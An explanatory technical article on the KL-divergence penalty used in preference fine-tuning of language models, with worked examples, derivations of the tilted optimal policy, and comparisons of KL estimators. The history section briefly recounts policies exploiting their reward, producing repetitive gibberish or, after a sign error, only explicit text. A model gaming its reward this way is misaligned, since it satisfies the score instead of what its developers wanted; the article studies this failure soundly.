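# KL divergence from a reference model in preference-based fine-tuning

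## What does KL divergence measure between two language models?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People compare pairs of responses, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. The model already writes fluently before this stage, and most methods are meant to keep it near that starting point. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951 to measure how much one probability distribution differs from another.

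### The models involved

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including an end marker that stops the response. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to y_T:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

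A model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could give to a prompt. The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards and a policy maps each situation to a distribution over actions. In preference fine-tuning, the prompt is the situation and the entire response is one action, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

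A language model is first trained to predict the next token on a huge body of web text. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same kind of prediction to example prompts paired with good responses, which teaches the model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. Next, a person compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, which creates a preference pair of a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe many others copied, used 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

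Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new response, and nobody can ask a person each time. Developers therefore train a reward model on the preference pairs. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, r(x, y). The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

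P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead gives a response a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

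*Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book lists some features of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model leaves out: they drift, depend on framing, and can be cyclic on complex questions. The model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which people mostly prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

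Before reinforcement learning begins, the developers save a frozen copy of the model, called the reference policy, π_ref. It is usually the model from the previous training stage, as Lambert notes. While the other copy trains, the training objective subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two copies.

### The definition, with three responses

For a single prompt, the divergence of the trained policy from the reference is

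KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The fraction compares the two models' probabilities for one response. Its logarithm, the log-ratio, is positive if training made the response more likely, negative if training made it less likely, and zero if the probability didn't change. The factor π(y | x) weights each log-ratio by how often the trained policy gives that response, so the sum is the average log-ratio over the trained policy's responses. For multiple prompts, researchers report the mean of this sum across prompts, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) do in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. There are infinitely many possible responses, so training code estimates the sum from samples.

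Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives A probability 0.70, B 0.25 and C 0.05, and preference training changes these to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Averaging log(π/π_ref) over the trained policy gives KL(π ‖ π_ref), which most of the literature calls the reverse KL and which the usual penalty uses. Averaging log(π_ref/π) over the reference gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

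| Response | Reference | Trained | Log-ratio | Share of reverse KL | Share of forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.560 | −0.224 | 0.392 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.182 | 0.055 | −0.046 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.792 | 0.538 | −0.090 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.368 | 0.257 |

C contributes most to the reverse KL. Training made it six times as likely, and the trained policy now produces it often enough for its large log-ratio to affect the average substantially. C contributes little to the forward KL because the reference produces it only 5% of the time. A contributes most to the forward KL because the reference produces it 70% of the time and training cut its probability almost in half.

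Papers don't all use these labels the same way, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the name. For example, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(π_ref ‖ π), the opposite of the usage here.

The totals are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, and one bit, the unit for base-2 logarithms, is 0.693 nats. If the reverse KL is 0.368 nats, responses sampled from the trained policy are exp(0.368) ≈ 1.45 times as likely under that policy as under the reference, taking the geometric average.

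The figure also measures how quickly an observer can tell which model wrote a set of responses. Suppose the responses come from the trained policy. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of that policy by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, so the log odds grow by 0.368 on average. Starting from even odds, it takes about thirteen responses for the average log odds to reach the equivalent of 100 to 1. If the reference wrote the responses instead, the observer needs about eighteen to reach the same level of confidence in the reference. The difference comes from C, which is strong evidence for the trained policy and makes up 30% of its output. A, the reference's most likely response, is much weaker evidence for the reference because the trained policy also gives it often.

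### Zero, infinity and the two directions

A single response can contribute a negative amount, as A does in the reverse direction, but the total is never negative. This follows from the inequality ln z ≤ z − 1, which holds for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. With z = π_ref(y)/π(y), averaging both sides over the trained policy turns the left side into −KL(π ‖ π_ref) and the right side into the total probability that the reference gives to responses the trained policy can produce, minus one. That total is at most one, so the right side is at most zero and the divergence is at least zero. The divergence is zero only if the ratio is 1 everywhere, which means the two distributions are identical.

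Reverse KL has no upper limit. If the reference gave C probability zero while the trained policy still produced it, the fraction's denominator would be zero and the reverse KL would be infinite. But the reverse KL grows slowly as the reference's probability of C shrinks. With the trained probability held at 0.30, each tenfold cut in the reference's probability adds only 0.3 × ln 10 ≈ 0.69 nats to C's share. Neural language models compute their probabilities with a function called softmax, whose outputs are always above zero, so the reverse KL stays finite unless someone deliberately removes tokens from the distribution.

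A response that the trained policy never gives contributes nothing to the reverse KL, because 0 × log 0 is taken to be zero. A policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.70) ≈ 0.357 nats, slightly less than the 0.368 of the policy in the table, which still gives all three responses. The forward KL of the always-A policy is infinite, because the reference sometimes gives B and C and this policy never does. A policy that always answers C has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats. Reverse KL is therefore large when a policy concentrates on responses that are improbable under the reference, and fairly small when it narrows to the responses the reference already gives most often.

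This asymmetry is one reason mathematicians call KL a divergence rather than a distance in the strict sense. KL also violates the triangle inequality, so the divergence from model A to model C can exceed the sum of the divergences from A to B and from B to C.

### Adding up over tokens

A response is a sequence, and the divergence over whole responses splits exactly into token-by-token pieces. This is the chain rule:

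KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_t E[ KL( π(· | x, y₁…y_t₋₁) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y₁…y_t₋₁) ) ]

The expectation E is over openings y₁…y_t₋₁ sampled from the trained policy. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum of token log-ratios. The log-ratio at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so averaging over later tokens doesn't change it. For a given opening, the average log-ratio of the next token is by definition the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.

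The three responses show how the divergence adds up token by token. Suppose A is the single word "Yes", while B and C both start with "No" and differ at the second word. At the first token, the reference gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "No" 0.30, while the trained policy gives them 0.40 and 0.60, which contributes 0.192 nats. After "No", the reference splits about 0.83 to 0.17 between the two continuations and the trained policy splits evenly, a divergence of 0.294 nats. The trained policy produces "No" 60% of the time, so the second token contributes 0.6 × 0.294 ≈ 0.176 nats. The total is 0.368 nats, as before.

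Replacing the weight of 0.6 with 0.3, the reference's own rate of "No", would give a total of 0.280, which is neither the reverse nor the forward KL of the responses. Comparing only the opening words gives a divergence of 0.192 nats, which leaves out differences in the rest of the response. Grouping responses into categories this way can never raise the divergence, because the discarded terms are never negative.

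Per-response KL is a sum of per-token terms, so it tends to be larger for long responses. For responses of a fixed length, it equals the length times the mean per-token KL, an identity that *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses in its derivations. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 20 nats over 2,000. At 20 nats, a typical response is hundreds of millions of times more likely under the trained policy than under the reference, even if the choice at most individual tokens looks almost unchanged. If a model's responses grow longer during training, its per-response KL can rise while its per-token KL stays the same.

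Amini and colleagues started with GPT-2, a small, old language model, which had already been adapted to film reviews. They tuned it towards positive reviews with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and measured a KL of 6.76 per response. If this is in nats, a typical response would be about 860 times more likely after tuning than before.

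*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports KL divergence per byte of text. Across 66 pairs of a base model and its fine-tuned descendant, the median was 0.40 bits per byte. Rounding a model's weights to 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, gave a median of 0.44, and randomly chosen models of different types were 2.2 apart. The texts averaged 972 bytes, so 0.40 bits per byte is roughly 390 bits, or 270 nats, for a whole text. This can't be compared directly with the figure for the tuned GPT-2, which is about forty times smaller, because the texts differed in length. Kishino and colleagues also scored a fixed set of texts from a public training corpus instead of the models' own responses, and approximated the divergence from differences in the log-probabilities. Their fine-tuned models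 had been through many kinds of training besides preference tuning. The numbers are therefore useful mainly for judging scale within that set-up.

### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

People often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", terms that come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Reverse KL averages over the fitted curve's own samples, so it heavily penalises putting probability in the valley between well-separated peaks, where the target has almost none. The best curve therefore covers only one peak. Forward KL averages over the target's samples, so it heavily penalises missing either peak, and the best curve stretches across both and the valley between them. Mode-seeking can be drastic. For a plateau built from a hundred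 identical bell curves in a row, the best single curve under reverse KL is only as wide as one of them.

Both fits are poor because a single bell curve can't have two peaks, and they differ because each direction of KL leads to a different kind of error. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with a flexible distribution that could take any shape over a set of discrete outcomes, and both directions recovered both peaks. Language models are much closer to the flexible case, so the direction of the KL penalty doesn't by itself determine whether a trained policy keeps several kinds of good response or only one. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, that depends mostly on the strength of the penalty and on how the rewards compare with the reference's probabilities.

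## Why is distance from the reference penalised, and which policy does the penalty favour?

With its KL penalty, the objective that reinforcement learning tries to raise is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))]

The first average is over prompts and the policy's own responses, and the second is over prompts. The coefficient β sets how many reward points are subtracted per nat of divergence. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular way, as of 2026, to stop a model from changing too much during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

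Because KL is an average of log-ratios, training can apply the penalty to each response separately. A response's score is then r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. If training has doubled the response's probability, its score falls by 0.69β, and if training has halved it, its score rises by 0.69β.

Suppose the reward model scores the three responses from the previous section at 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so its average reward is 0.35. The trained policy gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which raises the average reward to 0.90, but its KL divergence from the reference is 0.368 nats. After the penalty, the trained policy's objective is 0.532 at β = 1, which is better than the reference's 0.35, but only 0.163 at β = 2, which is worse.

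### Reward alone leads to a single response

With β = 0, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average score. If several responses tie for the top score, any mixture of them is equally good. With a positive β, there is exactly one best policy. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) may mean this when they list a well-posed problem among the penalty's purposes in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

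Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse". They argue that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would lead to one response per prompt, and that people rarely want a language model that can write only one story. They concede that in translation or summarisation a user may care only about the best output, but argue that a full distribution still helps there because it carries information about the model's uncertainty.

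*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to maximising average reward. It argues that the KL penalty, the usual remedy, only counteracts this pressure and so needs careful tuning. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which removes the advantage of outcomes that are already common. A KL penalty can then be used just to keep the policy near its reference.

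### Origin and stated aims

The penalty is older than large language models and comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) traced KL control to work by Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others between 2007 and 2012, and applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, kept a frozen copy as the prior policy, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory. They used both the prior and the rules because melodies learned from data alone wandered without structure, and the hand-written rules captured only part of what makes music pleasant. They also used the method to generate molecules written as strings of characters.

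Jaques and colleagues also compared two ways to use the frozen copy, and the comparison is easier to follow once the penalty is in two pieces. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the split:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y) log π_ref(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The other term is the average log-probability that the reference assigns to the policy's responses. The simplest method in Jaques and colleagues' paper added only this second term to the reward. The ideal policy under that method is deterministic and always picks the option with the best combination of reward and probability under the reference. Adding the entropy term makes the ideal policy random.

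Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the penalty to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and to rewards learned from human comparisons. They wrote that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks it was also part of the task's definition, because the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and relevant.

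Without the KL penalty, a policy rewarded by a classifier for positive sentiment learned to continue passages from novels with strings such as "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced more varied gibberish. Both policies averaged a score equivalent to 99.97% positive. Since entropy alone doesn't keep the text coherent, that has to come from the other part of the KL penalty, the cross-entropy term, which penalises the policy for text to which the reference assigns low probability.

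The same team found by accident that fluent text can still be bad. A coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model pursued bad ratings while training still held it close to natural language. The researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only after it had finished.

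The next two papers from OpenAI kept the formula. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They wrote that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single mode and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applies the penalty at each token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The model had also become worse at some public language benchmarks, so the team added a separate term that rewards it for predicting pretraining text. Evidently the KL penalty, at the strength they used, had not been enough to prevent that decline.

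Experiments must show whether the penalty achieves these aims. It may not do so automatically, because nothing in the formula refers to the reward model's accuracy. KL measures distance from the reference policy, while a reward model is most likely to be reliable near the responses that people compared. Those responses are near the reference if they were sampled from it, but Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries from several sources, including the original posters and earlier versions of the policy. Ziegler and colleagues mention a more direct approach, in which they keep collecting comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. This made a difference in their summarisation tasks but almost none in their style tasks.

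### Deriving the favoured policy

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) × { r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] }

The reward r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log { π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the quantity in square brackets. That quantity isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one. Their total is the partition function:

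Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now replace the square bracket with Z × π*(y). The factor Z comes out of the logarithm as a constant, and since the probabilities π(y) add up to one, the result is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term depends on the reference, the rewards and β, but not on the policy being trained. The second term is never positive, because KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical. So the best policy is π*, and the highest attainable value is β log Z. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive the optimum this way in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and recent papers such as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) state the final identity in the same form.

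The penalty uses the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference, while the identity uses its KL divergence from the target, π*. In the example at β = 1, β log Z is 0.559 and the trained policy scored 0.532. The shortfall of 0.027 equals the policy's divergence from π* in nats.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same answer with calculus, differentiating the objective with respect to each response's probability while requiring the probabilities to sum to one. At the optimum, the penalised reward r(y) − β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] is the same for every response. If one response had a higher value than another, moving a little probability towards it would raise the objective. At β = 1, A has a reward of 0, and the log term adds 0.559 because A has become less likely. C has a reward of 2, and the log term subtracts 1.441 because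 C has become more likely, which also leaves 0.559.

### What the tilt does to probabilities

Comparing two responses removes Z from the formula:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β]

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that a person prefers the first response to the second. At β = 1, the tilted policy's odds between two responses are the reference's odds times the human preference odds. The reference gives C one-fourteenth as often as A. People prefer C to A by odds of about 7.4 to 1, so the tilted policy gives C a little more than half as often as A. A smaller β raises the preference odds to a higher power, 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1.

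| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.561 | 0.330 | 0.109 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.99 | 1.70 |

B's probability rises at first and then falls. As β shrinks, a response gains probability only while its reward is above the policy's current average, and that average passes B's reward of 1 between β = 1 and β = 0.5. The KL column levels off just below ln 20 ≈ 3.00, the divergence of a policy that always answers C. In general, the KL ceiling is the negative logarithm of the reference's probability of the best response. For a long response from a real model, that can be hundreds of nats, so the ceiling does little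 to limit how far the policy moves from the reference.

At β = 0.1 the penalty still applies, but the optimal policy gives C almost every time. It gives A about three times in a hundred million, so it has collapsed for any practical purpose. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* correctly proves, in a corollary titled "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", that the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference does, but that probability can be too small to matter. The penalty preserves variety only to the extent that β is large compared with the differences in reward.

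Several other properties follow from the formula.

- Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. The constant multiplies every weight by the same factor, and dividing by Z removes it. This is fortunate, because comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model leave that constant undetermined.
- Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Only the ratio of β to the reward scale matters, a point that *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) builds into its definition of the penalty's strength. A value of β from one project means little in another unless the two reward models have similar scales.
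- Responses with equal rewards keep their reference proportions. If B also scored 0, the tilted policy would still give A 2.8 times as often as B at every β.
- Repeating the process compounds the tilt. If each round reaches its optimum and the result becomes the next round's reference, m rounds at the same β give the same policy as a single round at β/m, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* also shows. Two rounds at β = 1 lead to the β = 0.5 row of the table.

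A drawback of the third property is that the tilted policy keeps the reference's bad tendencies as well as its good ones wherever the reward model scores answers equally. If the reference gives one of two equally rewarded answers a thousand times as often as the other, the tilted policy does too.

### Why nobody computes Z for a real model

With three responses, finding Z takes three multiplications. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10¹¹³ different continuations. Computing Z exactly would require a reward score and a reference probability for each of them, and the calculation would have to be repeated for every prompt.

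Sampling doesn't reliably get around this. Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference's responses, so it can be estimated from a sample, but a few rare responses can make up almost all of that average. In the example at β = 0.1, C contributes more than 99.9% of Z, yet the reference gives it only once in twenty responses. A batch of twenty samples has a 36% chance of containing no C, in which case the estimate would typically be too low by a factor of about 4,000.

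Ziegler and colleagues used sampling to approximate the optimum in their sentiment task, where they knew the true reward. They drew many continuations from the reference, weighted each by exp(r/β), and compared the resulting reward with the reward that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), their reinforcement learning algorithm, achieved at the same KL. After two million training continuations, PPO was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could not draw enough samples to make the comparison at larger divergences.

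Knowing Z wouldn't be enough to generate text from π* either, because the probability of each next token depends on the rewards of all the responses that could follow it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies a simpler case, where each token in the reference depends only on the one before and the reward adds up over neighbouring pairs. One matrix multiplication per position, working backwards from the end, then gives the exact tilted distribution. (The paper's coefficient multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to 1/β here.) A real language model conditions on everything written so far, and a reward model scores the whole response, so this method isn't available.

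Reinforcement learning doesn't require computing Z, because β log Z is the same for every policy on a given prompt and so doesn't affect which changes to the policy raise the objective.

### A penalty or a limit

Some papers use the term "KL constraint", which suggests maximising reward under a hard limit of Δ nats from the reference. The formula above uses a penalty instead. For exact optima, the two approaches lead to the same family of policies. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the solution under a limit is also a tilted policy. The proof uses a Lagrange multiplier, the standard way to turn a constraint into a penalty. The multiplier corresponds to β in the penalised objective, and it takes the value at which the optimal policy reaches the limit.

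A limit of 0.368 nats, the divergence of the trained policy in the example, corresponds to β ≈ 0.85. The tilted policy at that β has probabilities of about 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26 and earns a reward of 0.918, slightly more than the 0.90 that the trained policy earned at the same distance. β is also the rate at which the achievable reward rises with the limit, so a small increase of 0.01 nats would add about 0.0085 points of reward.

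In the example, once the limit Δ reaches ln 20, it allows even the always-C policy, so it has no effect and the corresponding penalty coefficient is zero. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) works through this boundary case for a related problem, where an extra KL term measures distance from a separate target instead of the reference.

A KL penalty is equivalent to a KL limit on each prompt only if each prompt has its own β. Training normally uses a single β for all prompts, which matches a limit on the average KL and lets individual prompts differ widely. If all responses to a prompt score the same, the optimal policy doesn't diverge from the reference on that prompt. On prompts with large differences in reward, the KL can be far above the average, and the objective doesn't cap it.

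In practice, training also stops before it reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they chose a target KL and adjusted β during training to reach it.

### Responses the reference never gives

The tilted policy multiplies the reference's probabilities, so if the reference gives a response probability zero, the optimum does too, however high the reward. A policy that gave the response positive probability would have infinite KL divergence from the reference, making its objective minus infinity, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) explains for bounded rewards.

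A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a large enough reward can offset a low reference probability. If the reference gives response D e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times less often than response A, D's reward must exceed A's by 50β for the tilted policy to give them equally often. At β = 1 that is a lead of 50 points, which no sensible reward model would give. At β = 0.1 it is 5 points, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that people prefer D to A 99.3% of the time. D could plausibly get that lead because it is an excellent answer, or because a bad reward model overrates nonsense.

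The optimal policy can thus include responses that the reference would almost never produce. Reaching them in training is harder, because reinforcement learning learns only from responses that the policy samples. At odds of one in 10²¹, the policy would effectively never sample D unless training first made D's opening tokens more likely.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues propose that the penalised objective makes more sense as Bayesian inference than as reinforcement learning. Bayes' rule takes a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how strongly the evidence supports that possibility, and rescales the products to sum to one. The tilted policy has the same form, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence.

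Their appendix makes the analogy literal. It sets β to 1 and introduces an event O, roughly "this response is good", with probability exp(r(y)) for response y. Probabilities can't exceed one, so no reward can be above zero. Subtracting 2 from every score in the example meets this condition without changing the optimum. A, B and C are then good with probabilities of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying these by the reference's probabilities gives 0.095, 0.092 and 0.050, which add up to 0.237. Dividing each by this total gives 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211, the β = 1 row of the table.

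In this version the partition function, 0.237, is the probability that a random response from the reference is good. We can also sample from the tilted policy without any training, by drawing responses from the reference and accepting each with its probability of being good. The accepted responses follow π* exactly. Korbak and colleagues use this kind of filtering to connect fine-tuning with methods that change how a model generates text without changing the model itself. Both can aim at the same target distribution, fine-tuning by training a model to imitate it and the other methods by sampling from it.

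In the example, about 24% of draws are accepted at β = 1 and 5% at β = 0.1. In general, the average number of draws per accepted response is at least exp(KL(π* ‖ π_ref)). Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats in their human-judged sentiment task. A tilted policy that far from its reference would need more than 22,000 draws, on average, for each accepted response.

The Bayesian reading is most useful for separating the problem of choosing a target distribution from that of getting a model to match it. Either can go wrong independently. A bad reward produces a bad target even if the optimiser is perfect, and a model can fall short of a good target if optimisation stops too early. The equation J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*) already implied this separation, since the target and the remaining distance appear in different places, but the Bayesian language makes it hard to overlook.

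Korbak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning with a KL penalty succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. They point out that reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises the forward KL to a target and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. The first point is sound, but the second is weaker than it looks because the target still includes the reward. Without the reward, the target π* is just the reference, which a model can match without any training.

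The "evidence" here is a reward model's score, not an observation that the response is good, so any error in the score carries over into the posterior. In ordinary Bayesian inference the data determine how strong the evidence is, but here the developer sets its strength by choosing β. Halving β is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing such settings and doesn't yet explain why average reward grows roughly with the square root of KL during training, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. The tilted formula partly explains this pattern. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the tilted policy's average reward exceeds the reference's by exactly s × √(2 KL). But this result compares optimal policies at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues observed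 policies that were still being trained.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how far a model can end up from its target, using a yes-or-no check for valid output instead of a reward learned from preferences. Its models are tiny and predict each token only from the one before it, so they can't represent the target exactly. Across eight random base models, as the reward came to dominate the penalty, almost all outputs became valid while the entropy fell towards zero. Other models of the same kind came much closer to the target distribution, but the one with the lowest forward KL produced valid output only 43% of the time. Large language models are far more flexible, so the problem should be smaller for them, but they can't represent every distribution either.

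## How is the KL term computed during reinforcement learning?

The KL penalty is a sum over every response the policy could give, so training code has to estimate it from samples. Efficient exact methods exist for a few simple language models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but Amini and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect such a method for neural networks.

The KL divergence at a single position is easy to compute because the sum covers only the vocabulary. But the divergence over whole responses depends on both models' next-token distributions after every possible prefix, and there are far too many prefixes to enumerate.

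### One training step

At each step, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The policy and the frozen reference model then each process the finished text once to compute a log-probability for every token. Subtracting the reference's log-probability from the policy's gives a log-ratio for each token, and these add up to the log-ratio of the whole response.

Suppose the policy gives response C from the running example. Training has made its first word, "No", twice as likely and its second word three times as likely, so the log-ratios are ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and ln 3 ≈ 1.099, which add up to 1.792. At β = 1, subtracting this sum from C's reward of 2 leaves a score of 0.208. The same calculation gives scores of 0.560 for A and 0.818 for B.

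The algorithm then compares each score with a baseline, typically an average of the scores. It adjusts the model's weights to make responses that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. The average here is 0.532, so the step raises B's probability, barely changes A's and lowers C's. C becomes less likely despite having the highest reward because the policy already gives it 30% of the time, while the best policy at β = 1 gives it 21% of the time.

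PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalising the combined score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning and later used for its R1 model, keeps the KL estimate as a separate term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods. Because GRPO rescales the reward but not the KL term, its β is measured in standard deviations of reward per unit of KL, and a value tuned for PPO doesn't carry over.

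### Three ways to estimate the divergence

The names k1, k2 and k3 for the common estimators come from a short blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. All three use responses sampled from the policy and the ratio r = π_ref(y)/π(y). (This r has nothing to do with the reward.)

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½ (log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

The first is just the log-ratio from the training step. Its average over the policy's responses is the reverse KL by definition, so it is unbiased, meaning that it has the right average. The other two give different values for individual responses:

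| Estimator | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.560 | 0.182 | 1.792 | 0.368 | 0.98 |
| k2 | 0.157 | 0.017 | 1.605 | 0.549 | 0.69 |
| k3 | 0.190 | 0.016 | 0.958 | 0.368 | 0.39 |

Unlike the KL, k1 can be negative. It is negative for A, which the policy gives 40% of the time, and even its average over four sampled responses has a 23% chance of being negative.

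k2 is never negative and varies less, but in this example its average is 49% too high. Its bias shrinks quickly as the two distributions approach each other, because k2 and the true KL agree to second order when r is near 1.

k3 starts from k1 and adds r − 1, which averages zero: weighting π_ref/π by π just adds up the reference's probabilities, and they total one. The addition tends to be large when k1 is low, so it cancels some of the noise. It also makes every value non-negative, by the inequality ln r ≤ r − 1.

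Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2's bias was only 0.2%. When the true KL was 0.5, k2 was 25% too high, and the standard deviations were much closer together, at 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value for k1, k2 and k3 respectively. He concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

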